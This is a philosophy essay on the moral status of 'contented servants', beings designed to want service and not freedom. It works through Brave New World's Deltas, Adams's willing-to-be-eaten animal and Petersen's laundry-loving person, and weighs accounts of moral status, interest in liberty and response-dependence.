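# Beings Engineered Not to Want Freedom: Their Moral Status and Our Repugnance

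## The cases and the questions they raise

A contented servant is a being that matters morally for its own sake, and whose makers designed it from the start to want to serve and not to want freedom. So far such beings appear mostly in novels and philosophy papers. They interest philosophers because most people recoil at the idea of them, even though the usual objections to slavery (the misery, the beatings, the thwarted wish to leave) do not apply. It is hard to say what, if anything, justifies this reaction, partly because the best-known example, the Delta caste of *Brave New World*, involves several possible wrongs at once.

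### What happens to the Deltas

Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932) describes a World State that grows its citizens in bottles and sorts them into castes, from Alphas at the top to Epsilons at the bottom, with Deltas just above the Epsilons. To make Deltas, technicians X-ray an egg, chill it and dose it with alcohol. The egg responds to each check on its growth by budding, until it has become eight to ninety-six identical embryos. The staff match heredity to caste, then give embryos of lower castes less oxygen. The shortage damages the brain first and then the skeleton.

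In Huxley's nursery scene, nurses put a group of eight-month-old Delta infants in front of bowls of roses and open picture books, and the infants crawl towards them squealing with pleasure. The Director waits until all of them are happily busy, then signals the head nurse, who sets off a siren and alarm bells and then electrifies the floor. When the nurses offer the roses and books again, the babies shrink away howling. The Director says that after two hundred repetitions the aversion will last for life. The planners want the Deltas to hate books because reading might undo some of their conditioning, and to hate flowers for economic reasons. Planners once taught the lower castes to love the countryside so that they would pay for transport to it, but people who like primroses buy nothing else when they get there. The new policy is to make them hate the country but love country sports, which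 need equipment.

Speakers under the pillows also whisper propaganda to sleeping children. The only lesson the reader overhears is for Betas, who will look down on the Deltas. It tells them how glad they are to be Betas and that they don't want to play with Delta children, and they will hear it a hundred and twenty times a night, three nights a week, for thirty months. But the Director claims that all conditioning, whatever the caste, aims to make people like a social destiny they cannot escape.

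*Brave New World* presents this engineering as successful. Mustapha Mond, one of ten World Controllers, says that the lower castes are happier than the upper ones and like their work, which is light, childishly simple and followed each day by a ration of soma, a drug that removes distress. The Savage, a man who grew up outside the World State, tries to free 162 Deltas, members of a lower caste, who are queuing for soma at a hospital. He announces that he has come to bring them freedom and asks whether they like being slaves, but gets no answer. When he throws their soma out of a window, they attack him. Police restore order with soma vapour and a recorded voice, and the Deltas go home in tears, hugging one another.

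### Cleaner cases, and an old one

Bales (2024) begins *Against Willing Servitude* with the Deltas but concedes that their case "isn't a clean thought experiment". Two other invented cases come closer to being one.

In Douglas Adams's comic novel *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe* (1980), a large bovine animal walks up to a table of diners and recommends parts of itself. According to *The Cow at the End of the Universe*, a National High School Ethics Bowl discussion case, breeders have made the animal highly intelligent and made it want, more than anything, to be eaten. Arthur, a human newcomer, calls it heartless to eat an animal that is inviting him to. Zaphod replies that it is better than eating an animal that doesn't want to be eaten. Arthur says that isn't the point, concedes that it may be, then refuses to think about it further and orders a green salad. In the passage reproduced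 on the quotation site Quotewise, the animal disapproves of that too, because it knows many vegetables with clear views on being eaten. Zaphod has the better argument, but it shows only that eating a willing animal is less bad than eating an unwilling one, and eating the willing animal could still be wrong.

The philosopher Steve Petersen, in *Designing People to Serve*, quotes that exchange in a note and offers a gentler case, the most menial in a series of designed persons. She gets the same rush of pleasure from the look and smell of freshly folded laundry that other people get from a fine meal. She is a full person, with the same moral standing as the reader. Nobody has given her shocks, starved her brain of oxygen or offered her as food. Petersen admits that she still brings to mind the "gruesome" Deltas and that making her seems intuitively wrong, but he finds it surprisingly difficult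 to give a principled reason not to.

The idea is much older than either novel. In the first book of the *Politics*, Aristotle describes the natural slave as a human being who can follow another person's reasoning but cannot deliberate for himself, and concludes that such a person is better off with a master. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) condenses this doctrine into rules for a subordinate agent, including the rule that the servant takes part in reason by obeying.

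### Four questions

Readers of these stories tend to ask a single question, whether the thing is all right. There are at least four in it.

1. Does the being have moral status? That is, does it matter for its own sake, so that someone can wrong it?
2. Is its life good for it?
3. Is it wrong to make such a being, or to keep it in service once it exists?
4. What does an observer's repugnance show about any of this?

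Answering one of these questions seldom answers the others. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) uses the philosopher Shelly Kagan's definition of moral status: a being has it if it matters in its own right and for its own sake. The paper adds that beings with moral status may be owed very different things, and it treats which beings it is permissible to create as a separate question. On that question, it contrasts Petersen, who defends making willing servants, with Schwitzgebel and Garza, who worry in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* (2020) about makers who pre-install a cheerful desire for self-sacrifice. Both sides are discussing beings that matter as much as humans do, but they disagree about what that implies for creating them.

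Mond and the Savage argue about welfare. The Savage says that a man who spends his days on pleasant vices is being punished, because the vices degrade him. Mond asks what position the man has been degraded from. He says the man is perfect as a happy, hard-working consumer, and that anyone who calls him degraded has switched to another standard. Even if Mond is right about that, the state he defends could still be monstrous, because a good life can begin with a wrong, as when a kidnapped child grows up happy.

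Whether to create such beings is also a separate question from how to treat them once they exist. Bales addresses only the first and leaves the second open. One can think that nobody should have made the laundry-lover and also that, now that she exists, the decent thing is to let her do the laundry. Petersen goes further and thinks that if nudity came into fashion and the laundry ran out, people would be obliged to dirty some clothes for her. The Savage does not separate these questions. He hates how the World State made the Deltas, and he responds by taking away what they now most want.

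His repugnance raises a separate difficulty because its target shifts from the arrangement to the Deltas themselves. Within minutes he is thinking of them as maggots and as less than human. If disgust were a guide to moral facts, his disgust at the Deltas would suggest that they matter less than other people, which is the opposite of what he set out to say.

### Three ways a reaction could bear on a moral fact

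Suppose most people recoil from the laundry-lover's life and also believe that making her was wrong. The recoil and the wrongness could be related in three ways, which are easy to confuse because "it's wrong, I can feel it" could describe any of them.

The reaction itself might make the arrangement wrong. Some properties do seem to depend on people's reactions, and philosophers call them response-dependent. A joke is funny because people laugh at it, or would if they heard it. If it could never amuse anyone, it would not be funny. If wrongness or moral status were response-dependent, changing the observers could change the moral facts, and the World State has already changed its observers. A student there asks why the nurses bother to make Deltas hate flowers, hears the economic explanation, and falls silent in admiration. Anyone who takes this view has to explain why the Savage's reaction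 counts and the student's doesn't. The Savage would reject the view. He quotes *Troilus and Cressida* to Mond, arguing that worth lies in the thing itself as well as in whoever prizes it.

The reaction might instead be evidence of a moral status that the beings have whether or not anyone reacts to them. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, seem to treat reactions this way when they ask designers to build artificial beings that provoke responses matching the beings' "real moral status". A response can match a status only if the status exists independently of it. They also warn that human moral intuition developed in a world without such beings and might break down when applied to them, so our reactions may be untested as evidence in these cases.

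The last possibility is that the reaction causes the belief but gives no reason to hold it, as a bad mood can make a man believe that his friends dislike him, whether or not they do.

First Things reprints a variation on Adams's animal by the philosopher Julian Baggini. In it, Max Berger, a vegetarian for forty years, sits down to sausages from Priscilla, a pig engineered to be able to talk and to want to be eaten, and he feels a twinge of nausea. This may be a reflex left over from his years without meat, or the physical sign of a distress that he is right to feel. The nausea would feel the same either way, so Max cannot tell which it is by attending to it more closely. He would need to know what triggers it. Weisgerber (1999), in *Is it ethical to create special purpose sentients?*, a post to a mailing list, guessed that science-fiction readers would flatly refuse to engineer a servant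 species from human stock but would just as firmly accept artificial servants. If both kinds of servant had the same sort of mind, these readers would be reacting to what the servants are made of, and we would want some reason to think that the material matters before trusting their reaction.

The same relation need not hold in every case. Whether a job is degrading may depend partly on how people view those who do it, but how people view a baby on an electrified floor doesn't affect whether it is in pain.

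### Two distinctions

Much of the later argument depends on when the servant got its desires. Altering the desires of someone who already exists has an obvious victim, the person whose earlier wishes are overridden. A being designed from scratch has no earlier wishes to override, so anyone who objects to its creation needs a different reason. Bales therefore stipulates a servant that wants to serve from the moment it exists, and sets brainwashing aside. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) uses the same distinction for the opposite purpose. It imagines Emma, whose makers cannot create her already wholeheartedly endorsing her servitude, and argues that even if making willing servants from scratch were innocent, that conclusion would not extend to her case.

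When making a being takes time, it is harder to distinguish creating it without a wish from overriding a wish it already has. The World State works on both embryos in bottles, which presumably have no wishes to override, and babies reaching for roses, who plainly do. Bales notes a similar difficulty with machines whose desires change during training.

The other distinction is between lacking a desire for freedom and lacking the capacity to form one. Petersen's laundry-lover has the capacity, since he supposes that she can reflect on her wants and could in principle reason her way out of them, though she is about as likely to do so as most people are to reason their way out of eating. It is doubtful that the Deltas have it. When the Savage asks whether they even understand what freedom is, they stare at him, and Mond later laughs at the idea of expecting Deltas to know what liberty is. Baggini's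 dinner includes the extreme case, a "decerebrated" chicken that has no awareness, so it cannot be content and probably has no moral status.

A being's contentment seems to be better evidence that its life suits it if the being could have come to want something else. If the laundry-lover thinks about other lives and goes back to her ironing, that is at least some sign that the life suits her, whereas a Delta's cheerfulness shows only that the conditioning worked. Schwitzgebel and Garza want makers to leave beings with human-level moral claims free to explore values other than those the makers might impose, and *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* suggests that creating a willing servant may be objectionable because it denies the servant a chance to reflect on and modify its values. A sceptic will reply that a capacity matters little if the designers have made it nearly certain that nobody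 will use it. That seems fair, and it means the distinction is partly one of degree.

| Case | Origin of the wants | Could it come to want freedom? | What else might be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Deltas | Partly in the bottle, partly by shocks to infants | Probably not | Pain, brain damage, drugs, contempt from other castes |
| The animal that asks to be eaten | Breeding | Apparently, since it argues with the diners | It dies |
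| The laundry-lover | Design from scratch | Yes, by stipulation | Very little |
| The natural slave | Nature, with no designer | No, if he cannot deliberate | A master owns him |

### What the Deltas cannot settle

The World State wrongs the Deltas by giving them shocks as babies, since hurting babies is wrong whatever they grow up to enjoy. Starving an embryo's brain to get a duller adult is very likely wrong too. But we learn almost nothing about contented servants from these two wrongs, because neither helps us decide whether it is wrong to give someone a taste for menial work.

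To find out which features of the Deltas' case matter, we can remove them one at a time. If Deltas were bred never to like roses, there would be no need for painful shocks and no pleasure to override. If they were given all the oxygen they need, they would have the wits to imagine another life. We can also remove the soma and the sneering Betas. What remains is close to Petersen's laundry-lover, and anyone who still thinks there is a wrong would have to explain it without appealing to the electric shocks. This method can miss cases where two features are harmless apart but wrong together. For example, a strong desire to serve might be harmless except in someone whose makers profit from it.

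Mond would say that the subtraction is impossible. He tells the Savage that the Controllers once settled Cyprus with twenty-two thousand Alphas and no lower castes. Nobody was willing to stay in the low-grade jobs, and within six years there was a civil war that killed nineteen thousand of them. He concludes that an Alpha who had to do an Epsilon's work would go mad or start smashing things, so a society that wants contented menials has to stunt them. The experiment is fictional and proves nothing about real minds. Even if it had happened, it would be a bad test, because the settlers had Alpha conditioning as well as Alpha brains. Mond and Petersen disagree about a person with an Alpha's brain and a conditioned love of sewage work, and there was no such person on the island.

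## Whether moral status requires a wish for freedom

A contented servant has moral status by definition, but someone could object that the definition is incoherent. Perhaps any being that mattered as much as people do would want to be free, so a being without that wish must matter less, or not at all. To test this, we need to know what gives a being moral status. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*, some philosophers think moral status comes in degrees, and they call the highest degree, which ordinary adult humans have, full moral status. The objection could be that a being without the wish for freedom lacks full moral status, or that it has none at all.

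### What moral status might rest on

Sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, is the least demanding of the familiar grounds for moral status. Peter Singer, in *Animal Liberation*, used it to argue that an animal's suffering counts for as much as similar suffering in a human. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* argues that sentience is enough for moral status because suffering is against the interests of any being that can feel it, and we owe it to such beings to reduce their suffering where we can. Freedom plays no part in this argument. Petersen's laundry-lover enjoys folded linen and would presumably mind being burnt by the iron, so she qualifies for moral status on this ground.

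Other philosophers start from interests in general. On Joel Feinberg's account, which the political theorist Alasdair Cochrane adopts, a being has an interest in something if its life goes better or worse depending on what happens to that thing. Having an interest doesn't require wanting anything. A patient has an interest in a vaccine he has never heard of. The laundry-lover has an interest in doing her work, in avoiding pain and probably in staying alive. These interests would be enough to give her moral status even if she had no interest in freedom.

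Accounts based on personhood require more. John Locke, in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, distinguished a human being, a living body of a certain kind, from a person, a thinking being that can reason, reflect and recognise itself as the same thinking thing at different times. Locke mainly wanted to explain identity and responsibility, but later philosophers have used similar definitions to pick out the beings with the highest status. On such a view, species and material don't matter. In a lecture reported by Practical Ethics, Shelly Kagan pointed out that nobody thinks Superman counts for less because he isn't human. Petersen imagines a machine, the Person-o-Matic, that can build a person out of either metal and plastic or synthesised DNA.

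Kant held that rational beings are ends in themselves because they can govern themselves by reason. He also held that a rational being has to think of itself as free whenever it decides what to do. A being can think of itself this way without wanting a different life. Someone engineered to love doing laundry does so when she decides to wash the shirts first, so Kant's view doesn't support the claim that moral status requires a wish for freedom.

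One demanding account of personhood requires a desire, but not a desire for freedom. *Artificial Persons* (2026) builds on two "moral powers" that the philosopher John Rawls attributed to persons: a sense of justice, and the capacity to form, revise and pursue a conception of the good. The paper argues that neither power requires sentience, so a being that feels nothing could in principle be a person. The first power involves an effective desire to act from principles of justice, which a servant could have while wanting nothing better than to serve. To object that anyone with a working sense of justice would notice the injustice of her own position, a critic must first show that the servant's position is unjust.

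A contented servant fails to meet at least one proposed ground for moral status. *Moral patienthood*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, lists the idea, which it attributes to Brennan and Katz, that a being gets its standing from not having been designed for any purpose. The servant fails because it was designed for a purpose, whether or not it is contented, so a being designed to rebel would fail too. The idea is also implausible as a requirement, since a child whose parents had it because they needed help on the farm doesn't matter less than other children.

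### Removing the capacity instead of the wish

Suppose the makers go further and remove the servant's capacity to reflect, so that she could never form a wish for freedom. If moral status depends on sentience or interests, she still has it, because she can still suffer and still has things to lose. If the higher kind of status depends on personhood, she may no longer have that kind. Making servants content would therefore not weaken their moral claims, but on some theories removing their capacity to reflect would.

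It is hard to say how stupid a being would have to be to lack moral status. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* points out that sentience and cognitive sophistication come in degrees, so a theory has to justify both which property matters and how much of it a being needs. If a manufacturer made each new model of servant slightly less intelligent, anyone who defends a sharp threshold would have to say which model was the first to fall below it.

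The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* describes how the same theories, which base moral status on individual attributes, seem to deny full status to people with severe cognitive disabilities. Defenders can look for an attribute that more humans share, or grant some people full status by courtesy or by proxy. Others stop basing moral status on individual attributes, and some of them base it on relationships instead, which the next section discusses.

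Kagan proposes another way to include those people, "modal personism", in *What's wrong with speciesism?* (2016), though he says he isn't confident that anyone can adequately defend it. As McMahan explains the view in *On 'Modal Personism'*, persons are self-conscious and at least minimally rational, and they count for more than other beings. A being that isn't a person but could have been one also counts for somewhat more than an animal with similar mental capacities. If an accident in infancy left someone with the mental capacities of a dog, they would therefore count for more than the dog.

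The laundry-lover is already a person, so its status doesn't depend on this view. But for servants who can't reflect, the view oddly makes their status depend on how they were made. If technicians take a normal human embryo and deprive it of oxygen, the resulting adult could have been a person, so it counts for more. Suppose they instead design a being from scratch without the genes for a reflective brain, and lacking those genes is essential to its identity. A version with the genes would have been someone else, so this being could never have been a person. Kagan's own reaction to a human born in that condition is that it would count no more than an animal with similar capacities. One servant's toothache could therefore matter more than another's, even if both had the same limited thoughts and felt the same pain.

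McMahan thinks the view may not cover even the oxygen-starved embryo. He holds that each of us is essentially a being with the capacity for consciousness. If so, an organism whose brain is damaged before it becomes conscious never contained anyone who could have become a person. He also argues that if what a being could have been matters, what it could still become should matter at least as much. In that case, a dog might qualify once scientists could gradually raise its intelligence by inserting genes, and so might a dulled servant whose makers knew how to add what they had left out.

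The bioethicist David DeGrazia, quoted in BioEdge, grants that we may regret that an accident prevented someone from becoming a person, but doubts that this raises the individual's moral status. That seems right about the servants. The oxygen-starved servant's history is a reason to condemn the technicians, but much less clearly a reason to treat her toothache first. In any case, Kagan's view concerns whether a being could have been a person, not whether it could have wanted freedom.

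### Whether anyone owes the servant freedom

A being can have full moral status without having a claim to every good thing, so even if the laundry-lover has that status, we may not owe her freedom. The most useful argument about this comes from animal ethics. In *Do animals have an interest in liberty?*, Cochrane (2009) asks whether keeping an animal harms it even when it doesn't suffer. He says a being has an instrumental interest in liberty if liberty would make its life better by leading to other goods, such as pleasure, and an intrinsic interest if liberty would make its life better in itself. He argues that most humans have both interests but that most animals have only the instrumental one.

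Cochrane supports the claim about humans with two examples. One is Truman Burbank, in the film *The Truman Show*, who has a pleasant life and a loving wife but doesn't know that his wife is an actress and his life is a television programme. The other is a woman raised as a slave, who thinks her life is worth less than her master's and overwhelmingly wants to serve him. Truman is happy and the slave gets what she wants, yet Cochrane thinks both would be better off free, because they have the capacity to frame, revise and pursue their own conception of a good life and their circumstances stop them from using it. Fish, frogs, rats and cats have desires, but there is little evidence that they can step back from those desires and change them. Confinement therefore harms them only when it brings something else, like pain or boredom. A slave with a kindly master is still kept from doing things she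 is capable of, whereas a pet dog with a loving owner is not.

Schmidt (2015), in *Why Animals have an Interest in Freedom*, sets out the argument in steps:

1. A being has a moral right to freedom only if it has a sufficient intrinsic interest in freedom.
2. It has that interest only if freedom by itself contributes to its well-being.
3. Freedom does this only for beings that can frame and pursue their own conception of the good.
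4. Non-human animals can't do that.
5. So they have no intrinsic interest in freedom and no moral right to it.

None of these steps involves wanting to be free. Unlike dogs, the laundry-lover has the capacity that the third step requires, so on Cochrane's account she has an intrinsic interest in liberty and they don't.

Petersen uses dogs to make a different point. In *The ethics of robot servitude* (2007), he observes that retrievers have been bred to enjoy fetching, that letting them fetch doesn't wrong them, and that setting them "free" would seem worse. He then imagines a retriever with the same desires but the intelligence of a person, and says it still isn't obviously wrong to let it fetch. Cochrane could agree about the fetching but still think the added intelligence matters, because a dog that can ask whether fetching is worth a lifetime has an interest in being free to decide that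 it isn't.

Cochrane's two examples give less certain support to his principle when a being is designed from scratch. Truman is the victim of a huge deception, and the slave has learned to think badly of herself, which may be why we think they would be better off free. A servant designed from scratch might know exactly how and why her makers built her, and think herself as good as anyone. The principle covers her, but neither example involves anyone like her.

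The principle is more plausible because Cochrane doesn't demand much independence. He accepts that people may choose lives with a good deal of interference and let others make decisions for them, provided the choice is theirs. So the laundry-lover has an interest in being free to leave, but forcing her to leave wouldn't benefit her.

Rossi (2020) argues in *Pet Ownership and the Ethical Perils of Domination* that humans have an interest in autonomy because they desire to be able to satisfy their other desires without outside control, and that slavery is wrong in itself because it violates this interest. He thinks pets lack this desire. On his view, a contented servant who also lacks it has no interest in autonomy, and enslaving her would not be wrong in itself, though it could be wrong for other reasons. This implies that slaveholders could remove the central wrong of slavery by breeding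 slaves without the desire, which is hard to believe. The patient who has never heard of the vaccine still has an interest in getting it, which suggests that Rossi's idea of an interest is too narrow.

### Two replies to Cochrane

Schmidt stays neutral on whether animals have an intrinsic interest in freedom. He argues that even if freedom is only a means to other goods, keepers can't just supply those goods directly, because they often don't know which ones an animal will need. Its wants change as it ages, and humans can't ask it about them. Lack of control can also do lasting damage. Schmidt cites a 1967 experiment in which Martin Seligman and Steve Maier gave two groups of dogs the same electric shocks. One group could end the shocks for both by pressing a panel, and those dogs recovered quickly. The others later showed signs of helplessness. Schmidt's example of a better arrangement is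 Tommy, a dog on the street where Schmidt lived in Santiago. One family fed Tommy, but he came and went as he pleased, visited the neighbours and barked at cars.

Good design would weaken Schmidt's reasons for defending freedom. The makers of the laundry-lover know what she wants because they chose it, and they may have made sure that she will go on wanting it. The only reason left is that they may have made a mistake. Schmidt would say that this is enough, because he is defending freedom as a rule for many individuals over a long time. Among ten thousand laundry-lovers, a few will turn out not to love laundry, and the freedom to leave helps them and does little harm to the rest.

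A stronger reply is that the capacity to reflect is irrelevant. Wilcox (2021) argues in *The Intrinsic Value of Liberty for Non-Human Animals* that liberty is the opportunity to determine the course of one's own life, and that it is good in itself for any agent, whatever it desires. Valéry Giroux, whom Wilcox cites on freedom from domination, also takes agency to be enough. Wilcox imagines Florence, a horse whose devoted ranger plans every minute of her day and satisfies all the desires that contribute to her well-being. Florence never decides anything, and Wilcox thinks this harms her even though she feels no worse for it.

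Wilcox's most relevant argument compares two people who do whatever strikes them each day, which is mostly watching television or seeing friends. One could form a plan for her life but has never considered it, while the other can't because of an intellectual disability. Wilcox finds it odd to say that only the first determines the course of her life, since both choose in the same unreflective way. He concludes that if the first person's liberty is valuable even though she never reflects, her unused capacity to reflect can't be what makes it valuable.

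The first person is much like a laundry-lover who has never wondered whether to do something else. On Wilcox's view, the laundry-lover has an interest in liberty because she makes choices at all. She would keep that interest if her makers took away her capacity to reflect, so they could not reduce what they owe her by making her duller. Wilcox does, however, allow others to restrict someone's liberty more when she can't understand the consequences of her choices. Cochrane could answer that an option is worth having even if nobody takes it up, and that the first person has an option the second lacks. Both may be right, and the first person may have more to lose than the second.

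The example of Florence is less convincing. Wilcox says that in the wild she would have formed more specific desires, such as to swim in a particular lake or run with a particular horse. If so, she may lack a richer set of satisfied desires, and liberty would be only a way to get them. A servant's makers could also choose her detailed preferences, such as the order in which she irons the sleeves. It is harder to be sure that she would be harmed by a timetable that matched those preferences exactly. The answer depends on what makes a life good for the one who lives it, which the section on welfare addresses.

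### Petersen's dilemma

Petersen thinks that Kantians in particular will struggle to say what is wrong with having such a being do the laundry. His argument has three premises:

1. A creature designed from scratch to want to do laundry either has the potential for autonomy or lacks it.
2. If it has the potential, then laundry is one of its own ends, and a perfectly permissible one. Stopping it would wrong it, and letting it carry on doesn't.
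3. If it lacks the potential, nobody can wrong it by having it do laundry, any more than they can wrong a washing machine.

It follows that having the creature do laundry doesn't wrong it either way.

A Kantian could reject the first premise by saying that autonomy comes in degrees, and that someone who lives for laundry has less of it than someone who pursues wisdom and friendship. Petersen considers this the best Kantian objection, but he thinks it amounts to the complaint that the creature could have had a better life, which utilitarians can also make.

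The third premise is too strong. Kant said that a man who shoots his dog because it can no longer work for him breaks no duty to the dog, but damages his own humanity and becomes harder in his dealings with people. Petersen replies that giving a creature work it enjoys is more like throwing a stick for a dog than like shooting one, and he seems right. The comparison with a washing machine still fails, because a washing machine doesn't enjoy its work. If sentience is enough for moral status, people can wrong a creature that has no potential for autonomy. Petersen himself suspects that serious moral consideration begins with creatures that can learn, since they can compare how things are with how they want them to be. So this half of the dilemma shows only that the creature has no claim on Kantian grounds, and it could still have a claim to painless working conditions.

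The second premise is hard to fault when applied to a creature that already exists. Kantians who resist it tend to object to creating the creature. Epoché Magazine (2024) argues that persons have an absolute right not to be used as mere means, and that creating them only to serve us violates it. Petersen answers this kind of worry by arguing that a customer also uses a shopkeeper as a means, and does nothing wrong so long as he respects the shopkeeper's ends too.

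But the shopkeeper had ends of his own before the customer walked in, and they limit what the customer can get. The customer has to pay and can't stay past closing time. The makers of the laundry-lover chose the ends that they now promise to respect, so the promise hardly restricts them. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* makes a related judgement about Emma, the artificial being in its central example. It says that making instances of her just to test her would be wrong, even if each had a core desire to be used that way. Bales also resists this half of the dilemma by arguing that the design itself violates the servant's autonomy.

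Petersen can still respond to the mere-means objection by asking whom the makers are using. While they are choosing the design, there is nobody to use, and once the laundry-lover exists, she is doing what she wants. Later sections consider some answers to this response. Without such an answer, the dilemma is fairly successful on what to do with a servant who already exists, but it leaves open whether anyone should have made her.

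### Duties to a servant who already exists

Even Petersen, who defends making such beings, thinks they would have considerable claims on us. People would have a duty not to thwart their rational desires, at least where those are compatible with other people's desires. Switching one off would raise the same questions as human euthanasia, since it would probably want to go on existing. Nobody could own one, but Petersen suggests that a family might commission one as a servant. He compares this to paying an obstetrician to help bring a baby into the world.

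The family would also have to accept that she might leave. She is unlikely to reason her way out of loving laundry, but Petersen points out that Gandhi could reason his way out of eating and that priests do the same with sex. If she gave up laundry, forcing her to do it would be slavery.

Cochrane's argument also supports a right to leave, but unlike Petersen's, it applies even before she changes her mind. Suppose the family locks the laundry-room door and she never tries the handle. Petersen says that slavery requires forcing someone to work against her will, and nobody is doing that to her. On Cochrane's view she is already worse off, because the family, rather than she, controls whether she stays. A defender of contented servants who wanted to satisfy both views would leave the door unlocked from the first day.

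We may be unsure whether a particular servant can reflect at all. Cochrane is similarly unsure about great apes, whales and dolphins, and he recommends that states treat them as if they had an intrinsic interest in liberty, because they might. Petersen also wants a wide margin for error, because people who would benefit from having servants will be quick to accept arguments for having them. Both recommendations favour letting a servant leave, even one who seems unable to think of doing so.

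## Whether moral status could consist in how humans react

Sentience, interests and personhood are properties the servant would have even if nobody had ever met her. Some philosophers think that looking for such properties is the wrong way to find out who matters, because a being's moral status depends on how people respond to it and live with it. If so, people's repugnance might be part of what makes it wrong to create a contented servant, in which case nobody could show that it is wrong without appealing to that repugnance.

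### Status as a relationship

Coeckelbergh (2013), in *The Moral Standing of Machines*, criticises the "standard" approach of basing moral standing on a being's properties. He looks instead at moral relations and at what makes it possible for people to ascribe moral status at all. He writes mainly about robots, and is partly motivated by scepticism. In *Do zombie robots have rights*, he asks how we can know for sure that an entity has the property that is supposed to matter. *Towards a social-relational approach* avoids this question by requiring only that we experience an entity's features as they appear to us within a particular relationship and the society around it, not that we know its real features for certain. Gunkel, in *Robot rights*, also rejects the assumption that a thing's consciousness or suffering determines its moral worth, and turns to relational theories from continental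 philosophy.

People plausibly come to recognise one another's moral status through their reactions to each other. A family that had lived with Petersen's laundry-lover for ten years would not consult a theory of consciousness before deciding whether she mattered. But their relationship could reveal her status without creating it. Human reactions would be part of her status only if having that status were just a matter of appearing a certain way to the people who live with her.

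That stronger claim would let makers choose a servant's moral status by choosing her appearance. If they built her to look like a boiler, and nobody felt anything for her, she would not matter morally. The claim also fits badly with the advice in *Why Care About Robots* (Coeckelbergh, 2018) to be less certain and more cautious about moral standing. We have reason to be cautious only if we might be wrong, and it is hard to see how a whole community could be wrong about a status that consists in its own responses.

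### Diamond on what a human being is

Diamond (1978), in *Eating Meat and Eating People*, gives a subtler account. She is a vegetarian who dislikes the usual arguments for vegetarianism, especially those of Peter Singer and Tom Regan, who ask which capacities give a creature a claim to equal consideration. She points out that we don't eat amputated limbs or our dead, even people killed in car accidents whose flesh might be good to eat. She explains this by our view that a person is not something to eat, since a ban on killing people or making them suffer wouldn't rule it out.

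Names work in a similar way. When Dickens's Mr Gradgrind calls a child "Girl number twenty", he fails to treat her as a human being, but he doesn't deprive her of something she has an interest in, as he would if he took her inheritance. Diamond concludes that having duties to human beings is one of the things that give us the notion of a human being, rather than a consequence of what human beings are. Children learn the difference between people and animals partly by "sitting at a table where WE eat THEM".

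This helps to explain why Adams's restaurant scene is so uncomfortable. The animal is offered as food and also talks with the diners. Diamond could reply to Zaphod's defence of eating it that lack of consent is not why we don't eat people, since a man who left his body to a restaurant would not become food by doing so.

Diamond raises an obvious objection to her own view. If our practices build the notion of a human being, then a slave society's practices might build the notion of a slave and so justify slavery. She replies that masters make someone a slave by withdrawing part of the treatment that goes with recognising a human being, such as a full name or an ancestry that counts socially, and that at some level they know what they are withdrawing. A hard-headed slaveholder would think his neighbour foolish for freeing his slaves on his deathbed, but would think him mad for freeing his cows.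 Diamond also cites George Orwell's experience in the Spanish Civil War. Orwell couldn't shoot at an enemy soldier who was running along a trench holding up his trousers, because he had come to see the man as a fellow creature rather than a "Fascist".

Diamond can therefore criticise some ways of keeping a contented servant without first listing the servant's capacities. If a family gave the laundry-lover a number instead of a name and put her body on the compost heap when she died, they would be withholding what they give to other people. It would be much less clear that they were withholding anything if they gave her a name, a place at the table and a funeral. Diamond's account is more useful for judging how people treat such a servant than whether anyone should have made her.

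### The response-dependent formula

Sentimentalists, who base morality on feelings, have stated more exactly how a moral fact could depend on a reaction. David Hume compared vice and virtue to sounds, colours, heat and cold, which he took to be perceptions in the mind. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Response-Dependence* explains, John Locke had a different view of colours. He thought they belong to objects, as powers to produce sensations in us. Wrongness might similarly be an act's power to make us disapprove. Vallentyne (1995), in *Response-Dependence, Rigidification, and Objectivity*, sets out the usual form of the idea, which amounts to this:

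> An act x is wrong if and only if suitable observers, considering x in suitable conditions, would disapprove of x.

Under a parallel formula, a being has moral status if and only if suitable observers in suitable conditions would respond to it as mattering for its own sake.

A theorist who says moral status consists in human reactions still has to specify whose reactions count and under what conditions, and not every specification supports the theory. Vallentyne notes that a thing is square if and only if perfect squareness-detectors would perceive it as square, yet squareness doesn't depend on anyone's reactions. Defining the suitable observers as those who get morality right would likewise fail to show that moral status depends on reactions.

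The formula also leaves open whether the observers' disapproval makes an act wrong or is a response to its wrongness. In Plato's *Euthyphro*, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* recounts, Socrates and Euthyphro agree that the gods love all and only pious things, but disagree about why. A realist, who thinks that moral facts don't depend on our reactions, could accept the formula because they think good observers are good at noticing wrongs. A response-dependence theorist has to add that the act is wrong because the observers would disapprove. Koons (2003), in *Why Response-Dependence Theories of Morality Are False*, calls this giving the response a "truth-determining role".

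The theory is attractive partly because it avoids mysterious moral facts that exist apart from anyone's concerns. The philosopher Jesse Prinz adds that lying, polluting, vandalising and neglecting have little in common except that we disapprove of them. But the theory may imply that making contented servants is neither permissible nor impermissible. Vallentyne observes that this follows if some suitable observers approve of an act and others disapprove. Petersen and Bales are both careful and well informed, and they disagree about making the laundry-lover.

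### Engineering the observers

Suppose that making the laundry-lover is wrong and that most people recoil from it. Now suppose a government puts a drug in the water supply, and soon nobody feels any repugnance at contented servants. The laundry-lover herself is unchanged. People know all the facts they knew before, and they still condemn murder and theft. Has making such servants become acceptable? Petersen would reply that it always was, so the test is useful only to those who think it was wrong. They can use it to consider whether the wrong depended on people's repugnance.

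On some versions of the theory, the reactions that count are those of the people in the society where the act takes place, even if those people have changed. Creating the servants would then be acceptable while people took the drug and wrong again if the supply ran out. A manufacturer could make an unethical product acceptable by drugging its customers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism* describes the same problem with slavery, which would become right if we came to approve of it. The entry replies, citing C. D. Broad, that we would have become worse people. Prinz's own version makes an act wrong if any observer is disposed to disapprove of it, and right if any observer is disposed to approve. If one islander drank only rainwater and so still disapproved, creating the servants would be both wrong and right.

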